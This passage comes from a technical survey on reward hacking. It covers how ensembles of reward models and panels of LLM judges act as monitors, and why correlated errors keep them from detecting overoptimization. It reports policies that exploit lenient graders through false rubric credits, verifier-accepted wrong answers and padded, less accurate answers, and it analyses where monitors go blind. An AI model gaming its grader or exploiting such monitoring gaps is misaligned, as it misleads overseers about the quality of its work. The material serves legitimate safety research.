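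The finding is narrow because the questions had one-word answers, the controlled runs used small models, and the researchers did not optimize a policy against any of the reward models. Training on many comparisons also makes reward models with different pretrained bases more alike. This reduces the bias each inherits from pretraining but makes them depend more heavily on the same annotators.

The policy's base model can also matter. *RewardBench 2* (2025) collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked their own base model's responses higher than other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant. If a team builds its policy, driver and monitor from one language model, the driver and monitor may therefore both favor the policy's natural way of writing. Preference data had some influence too. Reward models trained on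 comparisons collected for Tulu, an open family of language models, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on another dataset did.

Much of the evidence on whether models with different architectures or developers make independent errors comes from language models answering test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Every pair in one large collection of results, and 97.5% of pairs in another, did so more often than chance would predict. Models with the same architecture agreed on errors about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models from the same company 2 to 7 points more often, depending on the dataset. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so replacing a weak monitor with a strong one from another company may provide less independence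 than intended. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten language-model judges from several companies provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

A team that downloads a reward model to use as a monitor may get one with the same base model as the driver. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that half of the 30 highest-ranked entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. If the driver was one of those 15, then 14 of the other 29 shared its base model family, so a monitor picked at random from the 29 would have come from that family almost half the time. Choosing a monitor therefore requires checking its base model as well as which team released it.

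## What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Two reward models can agree on a response that both overrate, as the ensembles did with lists and long summaries. A small statistical model shows how much of a driver's error a monitor reveals in such cases, and what engineers would need to know to work out the rest.

### A score with three parts

Write the score that proxy *j* gives a response as

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

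where *q* is the response's true quality, *c* is the shared error and *u*ⱼ is the model-specific error of proxy *j*. Assume that all scores are on one scale, and that the three parts are independent and average zero over the policy's responses.

Subtracting one proxy's score from another's cancels *q* and *c*, and so does measuring the spread of *J* proxies' scores. The expected value of their average squared distance from the mean is

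$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

which does not contain *c* at all. Averaging the scores has the opposite effect. The average still contains all of *c*, and the variance of its error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

As engineers add proxies, the second term shrinks toward zero while the first stays the same. Afrin and Shihab derive both formulas and conclude that an ensemble's average can be reliable even when its members disagree widely, and bad even when they agree closely.

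For a worked example, let every part follow a normal distribution, with a variance of 1 for true quality and a total variance of 1 for the two errors. The driver's scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Suppose the developer picks a response that the driver scores 2.5 standard deviations above average, which is about where the best of 100 lands. Its score is 3.54. On average, each part contributes to that score in proportion to its share of the variance, so the expected true quality is

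$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r_1] = r_1 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u)} = \frac{3.54}{2} = 1.77$$

The monitor's expected score includes *q* and *c*, but its own model-specific error averages zero because selection did not depend on it. The table compares two ways of dividing the error variance.

| | Mostly model-specific error | Mostly shared error |
|---|---|---|
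| Variance of *c* | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Variance of *u* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Driver's score | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| True quality | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Monitor's score | 1.94 | 3.36 |
| Driver-monitor gap | 1.59 | 0.18 |

The driver overstates the response's quality by 1.77 in both columns. When the error is mostly model-specific, the monitor's score is nearly right, so the gap between their scores is wide. When the error is mostly shared, the monitor's score is also 1.59 too high, and the gap is too small to give much warning.

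The gap is always the same fraction of the driver's overstatement, namely 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two proxies' errors:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

An engineer who knew ρ could therefore recover the true overstatement by dividing the gap by 1 − ρ. In the second column, 0.177 divided by 0.1 gives 1.77. But an engineer who believed ρ was 0.5 would calculate 0.35 from the same gap, a fifth of the real figure. An error in estimating ρ matters more when ρ is higher.

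### When quality falls

In this model, more optimization never lowers expected true quality. A response whose driver's score is 4 standard deviations above the mean has a score of 5.66 and an expected true quality of 2.83. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment did fall, so the model leaves something out. Either of two additions to the model would produce a fall.

Disagreement can miss a small number of very large errors that all the proxies share, which give the distribution of errors a heavy tail. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that makes its true quality 0, while every proxy scores it 10. A developer who picks the best of 10 responses by proxy score will rarely come across the trick, and the expected true quality of the pick is 1.1. For the best of 100, it is 1.6. Among 1,000 responses, the trick is present 63% of the time and the expected quality of the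 pick drops to 0.8. For the best of 10,000, it is practically zero. The gap between the proxies' scores doesn't reveal this decline. With the error variances of the first column, the gap falls from 1.4 at 100 candidates to 0.8 at 1,000, because more of the winning responses are chosen for an error that all the proxies make.

The other addition is an error that grows as the policy moves away from the proxies' training data. Let *d* again be the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the driver's score rises as *d* while true quality follows *d* − 0.1*d*², the shape that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n. Quality peaks at *d* = 5. If the monitor shares a fraction *s* of the driver's error, its score follows

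$$d - 0.1\,(1-s)\,d^2$$

and peaks at *d* = 5/(1 − *s*), always later than quality does. With *s* at one tenth, the monitor's peak comes at 5.6, and a policy stopped there keeps 99% of the best achievable gain. With *s* at one third, the peak comes at 7.5 and the policy keeps 75%. With *s* at one half, it comes at 10, where the whole gain has gone. The exact percentages depend on the curve, but a rule that waits for the monitor's score to fall can clearly tolerate only a moderate amount of shared error.

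### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

For *J* proxies whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab write the variance of the average error as

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Independent proxies would have a variance of σ²/*J*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models, the number of independent proxies whose average would be equally noisy:

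$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to account for respondents who resemble each other. Five proxies with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent ones. Adding more proxies cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which here is 2.

In the example, five proxies are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones in the first column, where ρ is 0.1, and to 1.1 in the second, where ρ is 0.9. If the developer chose by the average of the five and again took a response 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, its expected true quality would be 2.21 in the first case and 1.80 in the second, which is barely better than the 1.77 from a single proxy.

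A panel of language models acting as judges can be equivalent to only a few independent judges, because the models' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding any number of similar judges would not raise the total above about 2.6.

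All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case on average. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the human annotators, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion.

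Panels of stronger models don't necessarily have higher effective numbers. Hossain and colleagues found that their ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time, because a low effective number means only that the second and third judges add little to the first.

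An average correlation can also hide how errors are distributed. In some of Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were concentrated in a subgroup of the judges, so the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. Two ensembles with the same effective number may therefore differ in how often all their members fail at once.

### How much a search can gain from shared errors

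A developer who picks the highest-scoring of *K* candidates is searching for errors as well as for quality. Afrin and Shihab bound how much this search can inflate the score of the winner. If *v* measures the spread of the ensemble's average error, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

$$\bar{b} + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

Here *b̄* is the average of the proxies' constant offsets for the prompt. These offsets don't affect which candidate wins. With normally distributed errors, *v* is the variance of the average error from the formula above. For 100 candidates and five proxies, the second term is 1.6 in the first column of the example and 2.9 in the second. Adding proxies without limit would lower it to 0.96 in the first column but only to 2.88 in the second. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the term by 41%.

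Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss from choosing a candidate by score. This loss is the true quality of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one, and on average it is at most twice the square-root term.

The proof needs three assumptions:

- The proxies' scores are on a common, calibrated scale.
- The errors average zero over a stated distribution of candidates, apart from the constant offsets.
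- The tails of the error distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with matching spread (the errors are "sub-Gaussian").

The trick that scores 10 breaks the third assumption unless *v* is very large, and then the bound is of little use. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and have thin tails given all earlier results. They warn that repeated policy training can violate this condition because it moves the policy toward regions where calibration fails. The bound is therefore much more secure for best-of-*n* selection from a fixed policy than for reinforcement learning.

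The bound is also loose. In simulations with 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The simulations drew errors from a normal distribution, so they confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about real reward models.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Using ρ or *v* requires knowing the errors, which are the differences between scores and the truth, but engineers can easily measure only how the scores of two proxies vary together. In the second column of the example, the covariance of the scores is 1.9, which is the variance of *q* plus the variance of *c*. Engineers can't tell from the scores how much comes from each. With the same driver and monitor scores, the response that the monitor scores 3.36 is worth 3.36 if the 1.9 is all quality, 1.77 if quality has a variance of 1,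 and 0.18 if quality has a variance of 0.1.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Let *h* be any quantity that depends on the response and averages zero over the candidates, such as a bonus for length. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so if true quality were *q* + *h* instead of *q* and every proxy's error were smaller by *h*, the scores and their disagreement would stay the same, but the shared error would change. No calculation from the scores can therefore distinguish the two cases. The proof doesn't depend on the number of proxies or the shape of the errors.

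Engineers can get around the result by bringing in an anchor or by assuming some structure for the errors, for instance that a few hidden factors such as length drive all the shared mistakes. Afrin and Shihab cite CARE, a 2026 method that takes the second approach and can recover quality without labels when its assumptions hold. Engineers again cannot tell from the scores whether those assumptions hold.

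Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe a similar limit for a single automatic checker in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program accepts or rejects each response, such as by running code against tests. They use "hacks" to mean wrong responses that the checker accepts. Average reward can rise while correctness falls. For example, if the checker accepts 80% of responses and 30% of those are hacks, 56% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 90% and the hacked share to 40%, only 54% are correct.

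They assume that engineers have a complete record of training, including every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient. Since the checker's verdicts are the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong, the record is too. Three results follow:

- An alarm based on the record goes off as often when there are no hacks as when there are some.
- Even if engineers know that hacks exist, any method of labelling an accepted response has at least a 50% chance of error under some account of correctness that fits the record.
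- No adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses.

These results describe what anyone can guarantee in the worst case. A person who reads the responses and recognizes a trick adds knowledge of the task that is not in the record. A monitor trained on other data also adds information, but Afrin and Shihab's limit still applies to the errors it shares with the driver.

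Moya and colleagues tested the effect of outside labels on a 500-million-parameter language model trained to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used true correctness labels for all accepted responses, 97.2% were correct. With labels for a random quarter of them, 95.2% were. The labels were exact and the shortcut was simple, so auditing human-facing answers would probably give smaller gains for more work.

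### What an anchor costs

Most anchors contain errors, so measuring an ensemble's error against one gives the difference between the two errors. If the anchor's error has variance τ² and is independent of the ensemble's, the measured variance is too high by τ². Afrin and Shihab show that this excess looks exactly like shared error, because subtracting the same anchor from every proxy's score shifts all the scores by the same amount. Proxies whose errors are largely independent can therefore appear to have strongly correlated errors.

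Their repair uses two anchors. Let *E* be the error of the ensemble's average, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the anchors. If all three are independent and average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(E-\eta_1)(E-\eta_2)\right] = \mathrm{Var}(E)$$

because every product involving η₁ or η₂ averages out. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab raised the variance of each anchor's noise from 0 to 1. The estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

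The independence condition is hard to meet. If both anchors share an error *c* with the proxies, *c* cancels from both differences, and the formula returns only the model-specific part. The developer would then find a small error variance and have no reason to doubt it. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge, rather than two related language models.

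In their own test of learned anchors, they compared two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, on responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The correlation between the two anchors' rankings was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Estimates of how much quality the ensemble's choices lost also depended heavily on the anchor. On the open-ended prompts, the estimate was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. Mathematics answers can be checked exactly, and the anchors ranked a correct answer first on 73% and 66% of the problems that had one among the candidates. Nobody could determine which anchor was closer to the truth on open-ended prompts, which have no such check and are where learned anchors are most needed.

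Afrin and Shihab ran two further audits on real reward models. In the first, they used up to four reward models from three families to choose among 32 responses from two small language models, and measured errors against a held-out Llama-based reward model. Going from one model to four cut the overstatement of the winning response's score from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss relative to the best candidate fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. Noise in the held-out model may have made that figure too low, while any bias it shared with the four would have made it too high. Afrin and Shihab also tested only one combination of four, so the gains may partly reflect which models they added.

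The second audit tested all 31 combinations of five reward models on GSM8K problems, which have exact answers. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem. Choosing among them by the average score of all five reward models gave a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had a correct candidate. Using all five was 2.8 percentage points better than using one, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of five other ways of using the scores, including the lowest score, a penalty for disagreement and CARE, was reliably better than the plain average. Only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test is weak evidence about stronger policies.

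They then tried to turn the two-anchor formula into a guarantee, using exact answers as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of responses, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. All 855 resulting guarantees were valid, but none was informative. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, which is practical to check with exact programs but not with human raters. The guarantee needs this many pairs because it must hold for any bounded errors. A rough estimate of ρ would need far fewer labels.

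### When disagreement does equal error

In some settings, the rate at which two models disagree has been a very good estimate of their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The two networks in a pair had the same design but different random starting weights. On new images, the networks were wrong 33.7% of the time on average, and the two disagreed on 30.7% of images. When the two networks were trained on separate data, the average error was 34.1% and the disagreement was 35.4%. This match isn't guaranteed, because two networks that are each wrong on a third of images could disagree on none of them, if they made identical mistakes, or on two thirds, if they were never wrong on the same image.

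Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Suppose a network is trained many times, and 90% of the runs call each image in some group a cat while 10% call it a dog. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on these images with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The group is calibrated if 90% of the images really are cats and the rest are dogs. In that case a single run is wrong, on average, on 10% of the cats and 90% of the dogs, which is also 18% of the group. If the groups at every level of agreement are calibrated, the same equality holds for each of them, and therefore overall. The proof applies to any kind of model, whatever makes the runs differ.

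The calibration condition excludes shared errors by definition, because it requires that whenever every run gives the same answer, that answer is right. Kohli's judges do not meet it, since they were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they were unanimous. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and to none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six turned out not to be genuine shared errors. In one of the other four, all the models gave an energy per mole when the answer should have been per gram.

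Calibration may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one kind of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the other kinds. Disagreement still roughly matched error in many cases and, to their surprise, more often when the networks shared a pretrained starting point. The match failed when pretrained networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

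Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the explanation is circular in practice. Checking calibration on new images requires their correct labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Engineers also cannot assume that calibration carries over. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, even on familiar images, and worse again on images from another source. Jiang and colleagues added the caveat to the published version of their paper. Disagreement can still be useful, because error in the same experiment rose almost linearly with it, though the calibration measures did not explain why.

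For language reward models, the evidence is weaker. Disagreement was only a weak guide to error in Gleave and Irving's ensembles, and Afrin and Shihab tested in a small pilot whether it could still pick out useful training data. They trained some policies on preference data from the prompts where reward models disagreed most, and others on data from random prompts. Over three training runs, a held-out judge scored the first group 0.023 higher on average, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three runs are too few to tell whether selecting prompts by disagreement helps.

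Disagreement is also harder to interpret when a policy trains against one of the models. The policy's responses then depend on the driver's errors, so the driver is wrong about them more often and by more than the monitor. In the classifier experiments, the images did not depend on the classifiers, so both networks in a pair were equally likely to be wrong. In the first column of the example, the two proxies are equally accurate on ordinary responses, but on the chosen response the driver's error is 1.77 and the monitor's is 0.18. Their disagreement, 1.59, matches neither error. An estimate of ρ made before training is unreliable for the same reason, because it describes responses that the policy no longer writes. To correct the gap, engineers would need anchor measurements on the policy's recent responses, and new ones as the policy changes.

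## Monitors drawn from other model families

Several recent studies run the check without training any reward models. The driver is an existing language model that grades the policy's responses against a written list of criteria during training. The monitors are language models from other companies that grade the same responses for evaluation only.

Using monitors from other model families does not require a set of human comparisons to split in half, and the driver and monitors usually differ in pretraining data, architecture and developer. They can still be wrong together, because they grade against the same criteria and because language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

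### Grading against a rubric

The list of criteria is a rubric, usually written for a single prompt. For a medical question, it might ask whether the response lists at least three symptoms and whether it advises seeing a doctor. Each criterion *k* has a weight *wₖ*. The grader sets *sₖ* to 1 if the response meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

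$$R(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If the criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, a response that misses only the one with weight 3 scores 0.7. Every grader scores the same criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, which removes most of the calibration problems of reward models. One grader can still be more lenient than another, which produces a gap between their scores before training starts.

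Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, used a panel of three monitors: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. They compared candidate drivers' marks with the panel's majority vote on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, then chose a weak driver, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak driver is much cheaper to run, which is partly why such models remain a common choice. Most of its errors were in giving too much credit. In science, 19.8% of all criteria were credited by the weak driver but rejected by the panel, and 4.4% were rejected by the driver but credited by the panel.

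OpenAI made both drivers as well as GPT-5.4, so one of the three monitors is not from another developer.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against each driver in each subject, for a total of four runs. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 held-out prompts, and the driver and the panel graded the answers.

### The exploitation rate

The gap between the driver's score and the panel's score includes mistakes that the driver was already making about the untrained policy. Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know what training was adding, so they looked only at criteria that the driver had just begun to credit. Let *N* be 1 if the driver credits a criterion at checkpoint *t* but did not credit it at the checkpoint before, and 0 otherwise. Let *J* be 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion at checkpoint *t*, and 0 otherwise. With sums that run over every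 criterion *k* of every prompt, the exploitation rate at checkpoint *t* is

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

the weighted share of new credits that the whole panel rejects.

Suppose the driver credited 1,000 criteria of equal weight at the last checkpoint, 100 of them wrongly. It now credits the same 1,000 and 50 more, and the panel rejects 30 of the 50. The share of wrong credits has risen only from 10% to 12.4%, but the exploitation rate is 60%, so most of the policy's latest gains are false.

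The rate also includes some noise, because a policy's answers vary between checkpoints and some criteria gain credit by chance. Borderline criteria change most often, and drivers are probably least reliable on these, which would raise the rate even without exploitation.

| Driver | Subject | Agreement with panel's majority | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
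| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak driver's own score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it never indicated when to stop. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate in medicine started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for the policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, as it had for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

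The researchers evaluated the medical runs on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Under the weak driver, the policy's score on 1,000 HealthBench questions rose from 21.4 to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The paper reports that 25% of the gain was lost, but its table of scores implies about 19%. Under the strong driver, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and was 31.6 at step 450. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so this measurement was not entirely independent of the drivers. Each configuration was trained only once, so how much the peak would vary between runs is unknown.

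A high exploitation rate is not by itself a reason to stop. In the weak medical run, more than a third of new credits were already false at the first measurement, yet the policy's HealthBench score kept improving until step 200.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a similar stopping point without a panel. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. In all four runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

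*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check with a single monitor, a stronger model from a different family than the driver. Every 20 training steps, both models grade the policy's answers to prompts unlike those used in training. The researchers track both the gap between the two models' scores and the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the driver marks as met and the monitor rejects. Because this fraction includes old mistakes as well as new ones, it should respond more slowly than the exploitation rate when a policy begins to exploit the driver, but it should also vary less at random between checkpoints.

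### Mistakes that the panel misses

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 false credits from the four runs and sorted them by how the driver had gone wrong:

- In 36.0% of cases, the driver gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as one of two required points.
- In 34.6%, it credited something that the response had only implied, or a claim without the explanation that the criterion required.
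- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or general relevance in place of the specific claim.

The weak driver made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Those proportions also barely changed between subjects or during training. The researchers concluded that the mistakes reflect limitations of rubric grading in general, not weaknesses of one model. If so, monitors from other companies probably make the same kinds of mistakes, only less often.

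The evidence for that conclusion has two weaknesses. Both drivers came from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4, also an OpenAI model, wrote the one-sentence failure descriptions that the researchers grouped. Some of the similarity may come from the drivers' common developer or from GPT-5.4's way of describing failures. The sample also contains only mistakes that all three panel members avoided, so it has no examples of errors they share with the driver.

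Requiring unanimous rejection makes the exploitation rate a conservative estimate. Suppose the driver wrongly credits 100 criteria, and each panel member repeats the mistake on 20 of them. If the panel members' mistakes are independent, all three reject only about 51 of the 100 (100 × 0.8³). If they all make the same 20 mistakes, they reject 80. A majority vote would catch about 90 in the independent case, but it would also reject more answers that deserved credit.

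Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds for this reason, but that holds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. They tested the graders against medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion-level labels in each subject. They scored the graders out of 100 by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on passes and on fails. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3. The weak driver scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong driver scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science.

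By this measure, the strong driver was about as accurate as the models monitoring it. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits in the strong runs, and some of those rejections may therefore have been mistakes. The test used responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it does not measure how accurate the graders were on answers written by a policy trained to maximize a driver's reward.

### What the rubric leaves out

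A panel that grades from the same rubric as the driver can check whether the driver applied the rubric correctly, but it can't detect anything the rubric omits. The driver and the panel share the omission, so it doesn't widen the gap between their scores.

To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong medical run with the untrained policy on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

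In the second test, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. After training, the average rating rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The overall rating fell by about one point.

The researchers suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that test for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to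 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with different weights.

The overall rating fell less after training with the strong driver than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points with the strong driver and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. But the panel's rubric score in the strong runs peaked near the end of training, so a stopping rule based on it would have let these runs continue almost to the final checkpoint.

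The instructions for judging without a rubric favored the untrained policy's short answers. They asked the judges to rate conciseness and to score an answer that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. No human rated these pairs. Still, the same three models reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric on most prompts, so their agreement with a driver that uses the rubric is weak evidence of overall quality. At least one monitor should grade without the rubric, although its scores will need calibration before engineers can compare them with the driver's.

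### How often models from different companies make the same mistake

Monitors that grade without the rubric are still language models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that language models tend to choose the same wrong answers. It used results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models answering 12,032. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

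Models from different companies may not be distinct. On the smaller leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

When a judge has no answer key and relies on its own answer, it marks a wrong answer correct if it makes the same mistake. In the same study, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underestimated the accuracy of better ones. A monitor with this bias would give a weak policy credit for mistakes the monitor would also make. If the policy became more accurate than the monitor, the monitor would start marking correct answers wrong, and the policy's score could fall while its accuracy was still improving.

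Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same bias with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so the measure compares their observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

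Here *c*ₒᵦₛ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, and *c*ₑₓₚ is the agreement expected by chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate on ten-option questions agree about 81% of the time. If two models with the same accuracy agree 87% of the time, κ is about 0.31. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical models that are certain of their answers.

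Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 difficult questions. They used multiple-choice answers to calculate κ, a measure of similarity, for each pair, then had the judges mark the models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A monitor can therefore favor a policy that resembles it, even if the monitor had no part in training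 that policy.

Goel and colleagues also confirmed that errors overlap more among more accurate models. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers use as graders. All of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer, so it does not show how much models' errors overlap when they judge style, relevance or tone.

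### How much a mixed panel is worth

Kohli tested nine judges from seven families on classifying pairs of sentences, and found them equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. The result was similar on 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a task closer to what a monitor does, where the nine were equivalent to 1.99. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94.

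In Kohli's data, choosing judges from different families helped very little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 on average between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Using only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93, because the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

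The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used may therefore be worth much less than three judges. Kohli tested earlier models from the same three companies and found correlations of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.59 between GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.52 between GPT-4o and Gemini. Together, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors overlapped more among the highly accurate frontier judges they tested than in their main group of ten, even when the judges came from different providers. The equivalent number of independent judges could be different for rubric grading, where nobody seems to have measured it.

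*SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of language models to check labels for e-commerce data, found a larger benefit from mixing families. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But the 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Varying the prompt within a family added little.

A whole panel of judges can be wrong together even when the correlations between pairs of them are low. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that the error rates of single models and pairs do not determine how often a whole group of three or more fails. Suppose three graders are each wrong on 20% of criteria, and each pair is wrong together on 4%, as independent graders would be. All three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 4% of criteria, whereas full independence would give 0.8%. When all of them get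 an item wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can give the right one. Engineers who rely on unanimous verdicts should therefore measure how often the whole panel fails together, which requires correct labels.

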